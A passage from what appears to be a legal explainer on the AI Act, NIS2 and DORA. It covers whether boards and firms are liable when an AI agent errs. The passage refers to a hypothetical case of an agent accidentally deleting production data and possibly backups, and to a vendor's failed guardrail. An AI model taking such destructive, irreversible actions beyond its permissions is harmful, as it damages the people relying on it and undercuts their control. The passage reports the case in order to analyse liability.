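Even then, the act does not provide compensation for the clinics. Authorities can fine a company that neglects its duties, but victims have to claim under national law, where a breach of the act may help them prove carelessness. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the act suits agents, because it depends on lawmakers being able to assign each company a clear role and on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release. The invented case supports their doubt about assigning roles, since the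 vendor, the developer and the firm each controlled a different part of what went wrong.

### What European boards must do

Two other EU laws put duties on a company's directors whether or not an AI system was involved. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires their management bodies to take training and to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, including backups, access control and checks on suppliers. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules.

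Under NIS2, an event that compromises the availability or integrity of data is an incident even if it isn't an attack, so an agent's accidental deletion can count. In most cases, the directive would not cover the hypothetical firm because it is too small, but it would probably cover a hospital group that made the same mistake. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to NIS2 were still under negotiation in August.

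Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of the same name), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for managing the firm's technology risks. Using an outside supplier does not transfer that responsibility, so a bank can't satisfy its regulator by blaming an agent vendor's failed guardrail.

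These duties don't automatically entitle customers to damages, and directors are not liable every time an agent deletes something. A regulator would ask whether the board had approved sensible rules for access and backups and had checked that staff followed them. A bank's directors would struggle to show this if they had let agents change production systems without ever asking whether those agents could also delete the backups.
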